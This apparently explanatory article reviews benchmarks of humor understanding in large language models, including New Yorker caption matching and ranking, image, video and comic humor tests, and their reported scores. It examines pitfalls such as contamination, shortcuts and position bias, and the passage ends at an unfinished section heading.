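# Benchmarking humor understanding in large language models: what the tests measure and where they mislead

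## What a humor test asks of a language model

Humor benchmarks test how well large language models handle jokes. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare different models. In a humor benchmark, a model might have to match a cartoon to one of five captions, pick the funnier of two altered headlines, or identify the double meaning in a pun.

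In *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of the field, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) argue that jokes draw on knowledge that mathematics and programming tests don't measure, such as how words sound, what a speaker means by leaving something out, and what has been in the news. Among the benchmarks published with the 2025 releases of Kimi K2 and Grok 4, they counted nine on technical problem solving or structured reasoning and one on communication, which used customer service scenarios. Their case for humor tests is good, but it assumes that a humor score reflects an understanding of humor, and that understanding consists of several abilities, some of which a person or program can have without the others.

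### One caption, five abilities

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Editors choose three finalists, sometimes from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned the contest into a set of tests for AI models. Its first example is Drew Dernavich's cartoon of oversized coffee mugs, for which Bennett Ellenbogen wrote the winning caption, "Can you please pass the cow?" To follow the joke, a reader must see that the mugs are far too big and then realize that the coffee in one might need a whole cow's worth of milk.

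Recognizing that the line is a joke requires the least information. A reader who has never seen the cartoon knows that people at a table pass the milk, and can guess that someone who asks for the cow is joking. Connecting the line to its setting also requires the picture. A test of this might list the cow caption with four captions from other contests, including "They only allow one carry-on", and ask the model to choose the one that belongs to the cartoon.

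Explaining the joke is a harder test than choosing a caption, because a correct choice is weak evidence that the model understood the joke. A model could pick the right caption by associating cows with milk and milk with coffee, and miss that the joke depends on the size of the mugs. If the model has to explain the joke, a grader can check whether it mentions their size.

Predicting who will find the caption funny is a different problem, because it depends on the audience's taste. Another entry for the same cartoon, "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous," also fits the picture, and nothing in the drawing makes it a worse joke than the one about the cow. Hessel and colleagues therefore score predictions of the editors' choices separately from predictions of the crowd's. To write a caption as good as Ellenbogen's, a model has to start from the cartoon alone, with no list of captions to choose from.

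Researchers often rank these abilities. In *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of tests that use memes, cartoons and comics, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) put recognition lowest, then interpretation, then generation. They warn that progress in labeling jokes does not automatically carry over to explaining or writing them. The ranking is probably still too simple, because recognizing a joke may not require understanding it at all. An usher who has heard the same foreign-language comedy forty nights in a row can predict every laugh without understanding the words.

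Papers also differ in what they count as humor understanding. Hessel and colleagues test it through matching, ranking and explaining, while *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), another survey, also includes generating jokes. A claim that a model understands humor therefore means little unless it specifies the test.

### Getting a joke and finding it funny

Incongruity theory is now the dominant account of humor in philosophy and psychology, though disagreement remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, the theory holds that people laugh at something that violates their mental patterns and expectations. A comedian's set-up creates an expectation and the punch line breaks it. The psychologists Thomas Shultz and Jerry Suls argued that the pleasure comes from resolving the incongruity, when the listener finds a reading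 in which the odd element makes a kind of sense. The encyclopedia's example is Mae West's line "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution." The second half seems odd until the listener remembers that an institution can also be a place that locks people up.

In the cow caption, the request for a cow is the incongruity, and the size of the mugs in the cartoon resolves it. A model given only the caption has the incongruity without the resolution, which is close to what Shultz called nonsense, as opposed to humor.

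The linguist Victor Raskin's related theory of script opposition holds that a joke is a text with two incompatible readings and the punch line forces the audience to switch from one to the other. Superiority theories, which go back to Plato and Thomas Hobbes, hold that people laugh because they feel superior to someone else or to their own former selves. Loakman and colleagues point out that superiority is hard to express in a form a program can compute, and researchers who base joke software on a theory have mostly used incongruity.

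But incongruity alone does not explain why something is funny. Broken expectations also frighten and disgust people, and an audience can enjoy an incongruity without being amused, as when Oedipus swears to hunt down a killer and everyone in the theater knows the killer is Oedipus himself. Adding resolution is not enough either, because a reader can find the mismatch in a joke, work out the reading that resolves it, and still not be amused.

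That reader got the joke but didn't find it funny. A grader can check whether an explanation of a joke is correct. For the cow caption, the grader can check whether the explanation mentions the oversized mugs, and can mark it wrong if it describes the cow as a guest at the table. Some graders use a rubric, which is a list of such facts. Whether the caption is funny depends on who is reading, and a test can only record what some group of readers thought.

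Readers often disagree about which of two captions is funnier. In *Humor in Collective Discourse*, Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015) showed online workers 15,154 pairs of captions from 50 *New Yorker* contests. Seven workers judged each pair, and they could vote for either caption or answer that both were funny or neither was. Only 36.9% of the pairs had a clear winner, with one caption leading by four votes or more. Seven coin tosses would produce a lead that large 12.5% of the time, so readers do share some taste.

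*SemEval 2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), part of a recurring series of competitions for language software, included a task on predicting disagreement about humor. Twenty people aged 18 to 70 rated each of 10,000 short texts, and the software had to predict whether a text's humor ratings would vary by more than a set amount.

### Terms for reading a score

The chance level is the score that blind guessing earns, which is 20% for a choice among five captions and 50% for a choice between two. A baseline is a simpler or better-known performance that a new score has to beat. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (Hossain, Krumm and colleagues, 2020) was a competition on picking the funnier of two edited headlines. Its baseline always gave the more common answer in the training data and scored 49.0%. Human performance can also serve as a baseline, but test builders often leave it out. Bean,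 Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds in *Measuring what Matters* and found a human comparison in only 32.4%.

Crowd preference is the average rating or choice of many raters, and most tests of funniness use it as the right answer. In the 2020 competition, one headline about arrests in Sydney to stop a "terrorist attack" was changed to say "kangaroo attack". Five judges gave the edited headline a mean rating of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the software had to estimate that mean. An average doesn't show whether the judges agreed, which is why Bean and colleagues advise against reducing subjective ratings to a single figure.

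An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the output of other models. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of joke explanations, used one alongside human graders.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or discussion of them, in a model's training data. For example, the paper that made the cow caption a test item also explains it, so a model trained on that paper has been trained on the answer. Loakman and colleagues argue for explanation tests on the grounds that a program can label a joke correctly by chance but will almost never produce a coherent explanation that way. They are right about chance, but contamination weakens their argument because a model can reproduce someone else's explanation from its training data.

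A shortcut is a surface cue that yields the right answer without any understanding of the joke. Hessel and colleagues checked for shortcuts by training T5-11B, a Google language model, on the captions alone, without the cartoons. In their 2022–23 results, it matched captions to cartoons 19.4% of the time, no better than chance, as expected. But when it had to choose between a favored caption and a less favored one, where chance is 50%, it picked the crowd's favorite 59.4% of the time and the magazine editors' favorite 64.5% of the time. Some of this may be legitimate, since one caption can be better written than another regardless of the cartoon, but the model cannot have understood jokes that depend on a cartoon it had no information about.

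Contamination and shortcuts both damage construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If winning captions happened to have tidier punctuation than losing ones, a model could score well by checking commas, without understanding the humor. The word "construct" comes from social science, where, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, it means a quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether scores on different tests of one ability correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. If matching captions and explaining puns both draw on an understanding of humor, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other, and both skills should be less closely related to arithmetic. Only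 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

### From joke detectors to the caption contest

In the early tests, a program only had to classify a text as a joke or not. Mihalcea and Strapparava (2005), in *Making Computers Laugh*, started with ten one-liners, had a program gather about 16,000 similar ones from the web, and trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) to separate these from texts that were not jokes. Their best accuracy was 96.95% when the other texts were Reuters news titles and 79.15% when they were ordinary English sentences, against a baseline of 50%. The jokes were the same both times, so the gap must come from the texts they were compared with. Counting alliteration and rhyme gave 74% accuracy against the news titles but only 53% against proverbs, many of which also alliterate or rhyme. A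 program that can tell "Beauty is in the eye of the beer holder" from "Silver fixes at two-month high, but gold lags" may therefore have learned mostly to recognize financial headlines.

Radev and colleagues moved from sorting to ranking in 2015 because they thought the interesting question was which of many jokes is best. Much of the later work was done through shared tasks, competitions in which many teams work on the same data. *SemEval-2017 Task 7* (Miller, Hempelmann and Gurevych, 2017) was the first on English puns. Programs had to detect a pun, locate the word that carries it and identify that word's meanings. The 2020 headline competition drew 48 teams to its rating task and 31 to its task of picking the funnier of two headlines. The humor in each of its 15,095 headlines came from a single replaced word, so the organizers knew exactly where the joke was. The winning entry, from a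 Hitachi team, combined the predictions of hundreds of language models of the time and picked the funnier headline in 67.4% of pairs. Hessel and colleagues then tested matching, ranking and explanation together, using 14 years of caption contests. By 2023 they were testing GPT-4, a general-purpose model that could attempt all three from instructions and a few examples.

The formats now in use differ a good deal in where their right answers come from.

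| Format | What the model does | What the score measures | Usual source of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels a text as a joke or not a joke | Share of correct labels | The kind of source the text came from, or raters' labels |
| Matching | Picks the caption written for a given cartoon | Share of correct picks | Contest records |
| Rating | Estimates how funny a text is | Closeness to the average human rating | Crowd preference |
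| Ranking | Picks the funnier of two or more jokes | Agreement with human preferences | Crowd preference or editors' choices |
| Explanation | Says in its own words why a joke is funny | Correctness, or graders' preference over a human explanation | Human-written explanations or rubrics |
| Generation | Writes a new joke or caption | How funny judges find it | No fixed answer; human raters or an AI judge decide |

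## Matching a caption to its cartoon

Matching has a more reliable answer key than any other humor test because the contest's records show which cartoon each caption belongs to, so nobody has to judge whether the caption is funny. A correct match is weaker evidence of understanding when the wrong options are easy to rule out, and a model may choose wrongly only because it couldn't make out the drawing.

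### How the items work

Hessel and colleagues assembled 704 cartoons from the contest. For each one they took either three or six strong captions, which were the magazine's finalists, the crowd's favorites, or both. Each of the about 2,700 captions is the right answer to one question. The four wrong answers, or distractors, are strong captions from other contests. The researchers assigned them at random, but used every caption as a wrong answer exactly four times.

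In the item for the oversized coffee mugs, the correct caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" The other choices are "They only allow one carry-on," "Bob just came directly from work," "I'd kill for some cream cheese" and a line in which somebody at a window asks, "Your right or my right?" A reader can easily rule out the carry-on and window captions because neither has anything to do with coffee. The line about Bob could go with almost any cartoon, but it has no particular point here. The cream cheese caption is harder to rule out. Cream cheese and coffee are both breakfast items, so a model that merely looked for food and drink might choose it over the cow.

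Models get either the cartoon itself or a written description of it. The descriptions let the researchers test language models that couldn't process images. Crowd workers wrote down where each scene takes place, what it contains and what is unusual about it, and added links to relevant Wikipedia articles. For a cartoon of a book signing, they wrote that an author is signing books, that a big lizard stands at the front of the line, and that the lizard doesn't belong in a bookstore. They linked to the articles on Godzilla and autographs.

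### Scores from 2022 to 2026

Every matching score should be interpreted in light of the caption-only T5-11B result, which was no better than the 20% expected by chance. Every option in a matching item is a strong caption, and each caption is wrong four times as often as it is right, so good writing, length, punctuation and a memory of which captions reached the final are useless as clues. If Hessel and colleagues had instead taken their distractors from entries that never reached the final, the right answers would have been better written than the wrong ones, and a model could have found many of them without the cartoon, as T5-11B did to some extent in the ranking test.

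Any score clearly above 20% has to come from some connection between the caption and the cartoon, but the control can't show what kind. The model may have understood the joke, noticed a shared topic, or remembered the cartoon and caption from its training data.

The best model in the image setting was CLIP, an OpenAI program that measures how well a picture and text go together. After fine-tuning on the contest, it matched 62.3% of captions correctly. GPT-4, given descriptions of the cartoons and five solved examples, reached 84.5%. Three people who worked from the images averaged 94%.

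*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in April 2026. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 83.3% from images. The open-weight models tested, which anyone can download, scored between 42.7% and 59.4%, though the team raised some of those scores by training on the reasoning of expert captionists. For their July 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues reran the matching test on another group of models, and GPT-4o came first with 82.3%. The table combines the three sets of results.

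| Model | What it received | Accuracy | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | Captions only | 19.4% | 2023 |
| CLIP, no contest training | Image | 56.6% | 2023 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Image | 62.3% | 2023 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | Description | 75.1% | 2023 |
| GPT-4, five examples | Description | 84.5% | 2023 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Image | 56.0% | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Description | 74.0% | April 2026 |
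| o4-mini | Image | 75.1% | April 2026 |
| o3 | Image | 83.3% | April 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Image | 61.8% | July 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Image | 82.3% | July 2026 |

Small differences between papers mean little. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.7% in the April paper and 47.3% in the July survey, so the one-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o is effectively a tie. A few results in the survey also look wrong. Gemma-4-31B scored 22.3% at matching, barely above chance, and 12.9% in the same table for counting the characters in manga panels, where models a quarter of its size scored above 85%. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the questions were presented or the answers were read.

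The top scores also come from older models, GPT-4o from 2024 and o3 from 2025, so the best current models can probably score at least 83%.

### What a correct match proves

Random distractors make the correct answer unambiguous, but they also make many items solvable by matching topics. Hessel and colleagues reproduce GPT-4's reasoning on the book-signing item. In the correct caption, the lizard protests that it heard "eat", not "meet". GPT-4 explained the misunderstanding correctly, so it seems to have got the joke. But it also dismissed the other four captions, including one about the plague and one about how fast Major Tom was going, as unrelated to the scene, and that would have been enough to find the right answer.

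Vural and colleagues give a similar worked example, in which the cartoon shows a giant amoeba in an airplane seat. The correct caption is a complaint that he should have bought two seats, single-celled or not. One distractor is about men walking into a bar and another is about a medical co-pay. A reader can pick the correct caption just by looking for one about seats and cells.

CLIP's score gives a rough idea of how well a model can do with this approach. CLIP rates how well a text fits a picture, and it can't write a sentence. Without any training on the contest, it matched 56.6% of captions correctly, nearly three times the chance level and about as many as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a far larger model that can discuss a picture at length. CLIP may have learned more than topics from the 400 million captioned images it trained on, but it is unlikely to have understood more than half of the jokes.

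Matching by topic still takes skill. Three of the smaller GPT-3 models, given cartoon descriptions and five solved examples, each scored between 19% and 20.4%.

The topic that a caption shares with its drawing may not be what makes the joke funny. In one cartoon, a man files papers in a cabinet with a leashed tiger on top, and the caption reads, "You know, I'm gonna miss this when we go paperless." A model could choose correctly by connecting "paperless" with the filing cabinet and never consider the tiger, even though the tiger is what makes the line funny.

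Other items do require understanding at least part of the joke, beyond recognizing the objects in the drawing. Hessel and colleagues point to one caption that subtly refers to the primatologist Jane Goodall and another that relies on the stereotype that drug companies are untrustworthy.

CLIP, which worked from images, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, which worked from human-written descriptions, tended to fail on the same items. When GPT-3 was wrong, CLIP was right only 38% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were unrelated. GPT-3 didn't have to interpret the images, so errors in image recognition can't explain its failures. The overlap suggests that captions that are hard to match from either an image or a description are fairly common. The researchers tried to find out what made those contests difficult, but their best classifiers predicted the hard ones only slightly better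 than chance.

A stricter test would take its distractors from cartoons with the same setting. "They only allow one carry-on" is easy to reject for a cartoon with a coffee mug, but it would be plausible for the one with the amoeba on the airplane. Some readers might even prefer it to the real caption, and the item would then measure taste, which matching is supposed to avoid. Random distractors rarely fit the cartoon well enough to cause this problem, but their poor fit often makes them easy to dismiss.

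A score of 83% therefore shows that a model can match most captions to their scenes. A correct match is good evidence that the model got the joke only when the topic alone isn't enough to find the right answer, and the published scores don't separate those items from the rest.

### How much of the score is eyesight

Two runs of the same language model give the cleanest measure of how much errors in vision lower accuracy. Hessel and colleagues gave T5-11B cartoon descriptions written by humans in one run and by OFA, an image-captioning model, in the other. Accuracy was 70.8% with the human descriptions and 51.8% with OFA's. OFA made mistakes that would spoil most jokes, such as describing a cat as smoking and some mice as small people or hamsters.

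Some of the 19-point gap may come from the difficulty of spotting what is out of place in the cartoon, not just from poor image recognition. The human descriptions state what is unusual in the scene, which is half the joke according to incongruity theory. A model that reads that a giant lizard doesn't belong in a bookstore doesn't have to notice this itself. Most people would count noticing the incongruity as part of understanding humor.

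Vural and colleagues treat DeepSeek-R1's score of 74.0% from descriptions of the cartoons as an approximate upper bound on reasoning with perfect vision. The bound applies at most to DeepSeek-R1, not to models in general, because o3 scored nine points higher from the images themselves.

Later researchers have used GPT-4o to write the descriptions, but even a capable model misreads some cartoons. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, checked GPT-4o's descriptions of 379 cartoons and found faults in 89 (23.5%). In a drawing of three eagles, GPT-4o saw that two were talking but missed that they were gossiping about the third one's hairstyle. In another cartoon, two snakes meet while one is swallowing an animal, with the animal's tail still hanging from its mouth. GPT-4o described this as a turtle with a long tongue facing a snake.

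A bad description need not ruin a match, as one of the milder errors shows. GPT-4o described two tourists looking at a map at the foot of a pyramid, with a vendor at the top. In the drawing, one of the supposed tourists is selling the other a hot dog. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) contains a contest item for what appears to be the same cartoon, and its description includes the hot dog. One of its two captions compares grill marks to hieroglyphs, and the other begins "Of course it's kosher" and asks who built the place. Both jokes depend on the hot dog, and a model that had only GPT-4o's description would have to guess what was kosher. It could still pick either caption out of five, because hieroglyphs and the question of who built the place both suggest a pyramid.

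This may explain how GPT-4o can misdescribe nearly a quarter of the cartoons in one study yet correctly match 82.3% of captions in another. Many of its description errors are also small. When Zhou and colleagues corrected the descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the funnier of two captions rose only from 70% to 73%.

Other misreadings do cause wrong matches. One model trained by Vural and colleagues mistook a Viking for the Grim Reaper, apparently because of the shape of his weapon, and chose the wrong caption. A larger version made far fewer such mistakes. A low score from images is therefore hard to interpret without a score from descriptions, and few papers report both for the same model.

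### Edited images, video and comics

*HumorDB* (Jain, Feitosa and Kreiman, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,542 photographs, cartoons, sketches and other images in which topic does not help models identify humor. It includes 1,271 pairs, each made by editing only the funny element out of a funny image. In one pair, of a surgeon with a patient, 83% of people judged the original funny and 86% judged the edited version not funny. Models had to say whether an image was funny, rate how funny it was, and choose the funnier of two.

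The models beat chance overall but scored below people, most clearly in the comparisons, and they were close to chance on sketches. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image a model weighted most, and these rarely included the funny part, even when the model answered correctly. This hints that the models used shortcuts but doesn't prove it, because such maps are an uncertain guide to why a model gave an answer. When Liang and colleagues reran the funny-or-not task, the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 74.7%, compared with 85% for people.

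The video benchmark v-HUB (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares how models do with a written description and with the video itself, which most caption-contest papers don't do. It contains 1,218 short clips that are funny without speech, 267 of them from Charlie Chaplin's silent films. Models match a clip with its caption, explain the humor and answer questions about what happens. In the matching task, GPT-4o chose the right caption out of five 76.2% of the time from a detailed human-written description and 64.6% of the time from the silent video. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 72.6% to 66.6%. Adding the soundtrack helped some models, such as MiniCPM2.6-o, which rose from 36.2% to 44.2%, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

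Replacing descriptions with video reduced the quality of explanations much more than the accuracy of matching. One of the paper's measures scores, from 0 to 1, how well the events in a model's explanation match those in a human one. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell by more than half, from 0.342 with descriptions to 0.150 with video, while its matching accuracy fell by only six points. A model can apparently miss much of what makes a clip funny and still find the caption. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the same pool of annotators wrote the descriptions and the human explanations, so a model that copied from the descriptions would tend to agree with the explanations.

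The v-HUB items also have a weakness that Hessel and colleagues avoided. The right answer is always a "creative" caption, which adds something imaginative to the clip, and the distractors are always "descriptive" captions of other clips, so a model might find the answer by picking the odd one out. Models apparently weren't doing this reliably, since the best of them missed a third of the items and video-SALMONN-2 scored 24.3%, close to chance. The main results don't include a run with captions alone, which would show whether this shortcut works.

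Comics add a story that the reader has to follow from panel to panel. *Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PixelHumor, a set of 2,800 comics from seven sources, including *Peanuts*, *Garfield* and *XKCD*. Models have to detect the humor, classify its style, explain it and put the panels in order. Every model detected humor almost perfectly, but this means very little because only 33 of the comics count as not humorous, so a program that called everything funny would be right 98.8% of the time.

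To test whether models could follow the sequence, the researchers put random numbers on the panels and asked for the numbers in the right order. Gemini 1.5 Pro ordered 64.5% of the comics correctly and GPT-4o 61.4%. Many wrong answers came from models ignoring the numbering or miscounting the panels, which are errors in reading the page rather than in understanding the joke.

GPT-4o had a different problem with an *XKCD* comic about a rocket launch. It identified both the rocket and Santa Claus but described Santa as hijacking the rocket, when the joke is that the rocket is about to hit him. Models were also worse than people at explaining comics. In 48 of 70 comics, judges preferred a human explanation to those of all six models.

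Two different datasets are named YesBut. The one in *SatireDecoder* (2025), by Nandy and colleagues, consists of satirical images whose left half shows a normal scene and whose right half conflicts with it. The other, by Hu and colleagues, consists of two-panel comics that *One missing piece in Vision and Language* (2024) describes as creating a humorous contradiction. The second version of Hu's dataset asks models to choose the right moral or title for a comic. In the rerun by Liang and colleagues, the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 84.7% on morals and 83.3% on titles, compared with 91.3% and 97.5% for people.

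The ranking of the models changes considerably between these tests. GPT-4o beat Qwen3.5-27B by 20 points at matching captions but lost to it by 15 points on HumorDB and by about three to four on YesBut. If the tests all measured one ability, a lead that large should not reverse.

Familiarity with the magazine is one possible reason. Vural and colleagues raise this possibility for o3 and o4-mini, and mention that OpenAI has a deal to display content from Condé Nast, the publisher of *The New Yorker*, in its products. They acknowledge that the deal doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the captions. But a model familiar with the magazine could have an advantage in the caption contest that it wouldn't have with a doctored photograph of a surgeon.

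## Choosing the funnier joke

A ranking item presents two captions written for the same cartoon and asks which is funnier. Contest records can't determine that, so the answer has to come from readers or editors. *Anamnesis* (2026), which describes a platform that simulates survey respondents by giving language models backstories, includes one such pair. The first caption is "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center" and the second, which is the correct answer, is "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today." A reader who prefers the first gets the item wrong, even though they may have understood both jokes.

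### How readers rank the captions

Since contest 530, *The New Yorker* has asked readers to rate the entries online. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released the results of 365 contests, with 2.2 million captions and 284 million ratings. Editors first remove entries that aren't humorous, are offensive or contain personal information. Readers then rate captions as "funny" (3 points), "somewhat funny" (2) or "unfunny" (1), and the average determines a caption's rank. The mean rating is 1.21, and even the ten best captions in a contest average only 1.82, below "somewhat funny".

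A typical contest has about 6,000 captions and 780,000 ratings, an average of about 130 per caption. The site uses a bandit algorithm, which sends more ratings to the captions that are doing best, because an even split would give most of the ratings to captions with no chance of winning. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to divide his coins between trying every machine and playing the one that has paid best so far.

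In the plain version of the algorithm, every caption has a score:

average rating + √(2 ln(4N²) / N)

N is the number of ratings the caption has received, and the next reader sees the caption with the highest score. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as ratings come in, from 0.49 points after 85 ratings to 0.19 after 821. A caption that averages 1.2 after 85 ratings therefore scores 1.69, while one that averages 1.82 after 821 ratings scores 2.01, so readers will keep seeing the second caption.

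Those two counts are the real averages for the bottom half of the captions and for the top 5%. Conference slides by Zhang and colleagues list 1,000 to 5,000 ratings for the leading captions and under 100 for those unlikely to win.

This method is good at finding a winner but poor at ranking the other captions. With 85 ratings on a three-point scale, an average is uncertain by roughly a tenth of a point either way. The scale starts at 1 and the mean is 1.21, so most of the 3,000 captions in the bottom half probably lie within about 0.2 points of one another. The caption at rank 5,000 could easily be funnier than the one at rank 4,000. A caption that happens to get a few harsh ratings early also gets fewer later ratings, which might have raised its average.

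Most ranking tests avoid that region. Rank 1000 is in the top sixth of a typical contest, and rank 300 is in the top 5%. The order of ranks 1003 and 1007 may be close to arbitrary, but this matters little when the test compares both with the top ten. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule to choose pairs for training models, requiring the two ratings to be at least three standard deviations apart. Test builders could apply the same rule to their questions.

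### Editors and readers

In the contests with online ratings, the editors choose their finalists after readers have voted, so their choices are not independent of the readers'. The two sets of choices still differ enough to need separate scores.

Hessel and colleagues paired captions written for the same cartoon. The better caption in each pair is either an editors' finalist or one of the crowd's five favorites, and the other is an ordinary entry. Where they had crowd ratings, they took the ordinary entries from the middle third. For older contests without ratings, they used a language model to discard the quarter that looked worst. They also thinned out entries that made the same joke, such as the 100 versions of "tastes like chicken" submitted for a cartoon of monsters eating buildings in New York.

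In 2023, GPT-4 picked the crowd's favorite 73.3% of the time and the editors' choice 68.2% of the time, working from descriptions and five solved examples. GPT-3.5 scored about 55% on both. The three people who tried the test scored 83.7% on the crowd's favorites and 64.6% on the editors' choices, a much wider gap than either model's.

Hessel and colleagues suggest that the crowd may be the more reliable target because it is much larger. Individual quirks mostly cancel out across thousands of readers, but not across a few editors. Editors may also choose captions for reasons other than how funny they are, such as wanting three finalists with different jokes.

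Editors' tastes may be easier to describe than those of community voters. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 kinds of human judgment in seven fields, including humor. They compared predictions based on written criteria with those of models trained directly on the texts and the judgments. Written criteria captured most of the predictable part of editors' and prize juries' choices, but less of the predictable part of community votes. If the same is true of cartoon captions, a program could learn a good deal about what the editors like from the captions' wording alone.

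### How the choice of captions sets the difficulty

Zhang and colleagues took one caption from ranks 1–10 and the other from ranks 1000–1009. Zhou and colleagues repeated this test in 2025 with newer models and added a harder one that pairs ranks 30–39 with ranks 300–309. They gave the models a lot of help, including five solved examples and an explanation of each caption written by OpenAI's o1-preview.

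*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, raised the number of options to ten. One caption comes from the top ten and the rest from around rank 1000. In the sample item, two people are drinking wine in a restaurant and one is wearing a suit of armor. The options include "Sorry. It's laundry day", "So that's your best suit?" and "In vino veritas? Surely you joust." The right answer is "This is not what I expected when you said you were middle aged."

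None of the models in the table had any training on the contest, apart from the solved examples in some of the prompts.

| Choice | Chance | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd favorite or ordinary entry | 50% | GPT-4 73.3%, GPT-3.5 55.6% | Hessel and colleagues, 2023 |
| Editors' finalist or ordinary entry | 50% | GPT-4 68.2%, GPT-3.5 55.2% | Hessel and colleagues, 2023 |
| Ranks 1–10 or 1000–1009 | 50% | GPT-4 Turbo 67%, GPT-4o 65% | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
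| Ranks 1–10 or 1000–1009 | 50% | o1 69%, GPT-4o 67.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.8%, o3-mini 60.7%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 51.8% | Zhou and colleagues, 2025 |
| Ranks 30–39 or 300–309 | 50% | o1 58%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54%, GPT-4o 53.9%, o3-mini 53.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 50.6% | Zhou and colleagues, 2025 |
| One top-ten caption among ten | 10% | GPT-4o 23%, DeepSeek-R1 20%, o3-mini 16%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 11% | Kazemi and colleagues, 2025 |

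All of these models are now out of date, so the table is a better guide to the tests than to what current models can do. Every model except Gemini, which was already near chance, scored 7 to 14 points lower when the gap in rank was narrower. This is probably mainly because readers like the two captions almost equally, not because the ratings are unreliable. Ranks 30 and 300 both fall in the top 5%, where captions get hundreds of ratings. Five experts on the contest also found the close pairs hard, averaging 61.6%.

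Most of GPT-4o's fall from 67% on pairs to 23% with ten options can be explained by the larger number of rivals the top caption has to beat. Suppose a model's rating of each caption includes some normally distributed random error, and the top caption's rating is slightly higher on average. If that advantage is just big enough for the top caption to beat one rival 67% of the time, it will beat nine rivals at once about 23% of the time. The same calculation predicts that o3-mini, which scored 60.7% on pairs, would score 17% with ten options, and its actual score was 16%.

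The close fit is partly luck, because the two teams set up their tests differently. Kazemi and colleagues supplied only a literal description of each cartoon, written by GPT-4o, with no note on what was odd about it. Still, we don't need to assume that testing with ten options reveals a weakness that testing with two misses.

Extra reasoning helped surprisingly little with the captions. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 7 points lower than GPT-4o on them, even though it scored 90% on the benchmark's task of counting objects in long lists, where GPT-4o scored 6.5%. Kazemi and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, with large gains on formal problems and small gains or losses on humor, sarcasm and common sense.

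Comparing captions in groups makes the task easier for models. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo the captions ranked 1–10 and those ranked 1000–1009, and asked which group was funnier. It was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 66.5% for single pairs with the same descriptions. Errors about individual captions presumably cancel out somewhat over a group of ten.

The GPT-4 models also showed a strong position bias. They preferred whichever group was labeled A, and for some cartoons they still chose A after the researchers swapped the groups. The researchers corrected for this by requiring A's log probability to exceed B's by a margin, which they tuned on a small set of examples with known answers. A test builder who doesn't check for this bias could mistake it for a poor sense of humor.

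Small samples can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues tried nine personas, such as a lawyer or a literature student, on 200 of their top-ten pairs, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% with the best one. On the full test set, again with the best persona, it scored 67.3%. When someone tries ten prompts on 200 pairs and reports only the best score, chance will tend to have inflated that score.

### Picking the winner without the cartoon

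In the study by Hessel and colleagues, people who could see the cartoons agreed with the editors 64.6% of the time, and a T5-11B model given only the captions scored 64.5%. The near tie is partly chance, because the human figure rests on fewer than 300 judgments. The comparison is also uneven, since T5-11B had trained on other contests and the people had not. Even so, knowing how finalists tend to read helped about as much on this test as seeing the cartoon and getting the joke.

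The crowd's favorites were different. There the people beat the caption-only model by 24 points.

When Hessel and colleagues gave T5-11B human-written descriptions of the cartoons, its ranking score rose by only 1.1 points on the editors' choices and 2.9 points on the crowd's favorites. The same descriptions had raised its matching score from chance to 70.8%, so the model could evidently use them.

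Length and punctuation can't explain how the model managed without the cartoon, because Hessel and colleagues paired each strong caption with an ordinary one that was similar in both. They also matched the captions on quality, which another language model estimated from the wording alone. That second model was trained on crowd ratings, however, so the matched captions could still differ in wording that appeals to editors in particular.

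House style is therefore a likely cue. Hessel and colleagues note that the worst entries lack the feel of a *New Yorker* caption, and they warn that the preferences in their data may favor captions that resemble earlier winners. They also list features that helped earlier researchers pick out funny captions, including readability, proper nouns and sentiment. Copy-editing could be another cue. If the magazine edited the finalists' captions but left the ordinary entries as readers typed them, small differences in spelling or comma placement could reveal the finalist, even with the amount of punctuation held equal.

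Whatever the cue is, a ranking score of 65% on editors' choices isn't evidence that a model understood the cartoons, because a model that wasn't given the cartoons scored the same.

### Cards Against Humanity

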